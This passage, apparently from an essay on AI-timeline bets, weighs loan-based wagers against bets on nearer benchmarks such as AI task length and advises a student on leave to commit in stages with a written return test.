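A bank might lend her the same $10,000 at 8%, in which case she would owe $11,664 after two years. The reader who offered the bet therefore suggested that believers borrow from banks before coming to him. The sceptic also has to trust that someone who has stopped saving will be able to pay. Bets on nearer questions avoid both problems. Two people could bet today on whether OpenAI's 80% task length will pass an hour by October 2027, and both would still want the money when the bet was settled.

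None of these helps someone who has already taken an irreversible step, so the most useful remedy is to commit in stages and attach a test to each stage. The student on leave could write to her university now to confirm her right to return. She could also write down that she will go back in September 2027 unless the length of real tasks that AI can do has at least quadrupled since October 2026 and she has found work she couldn't have done as a student. She should give a copy to a friend who disagrees with her about AI, because by the summer she will have spent months among people who share her timeline, and if Demski is any guide, that will have changed what she thinks counts as quadrupling.
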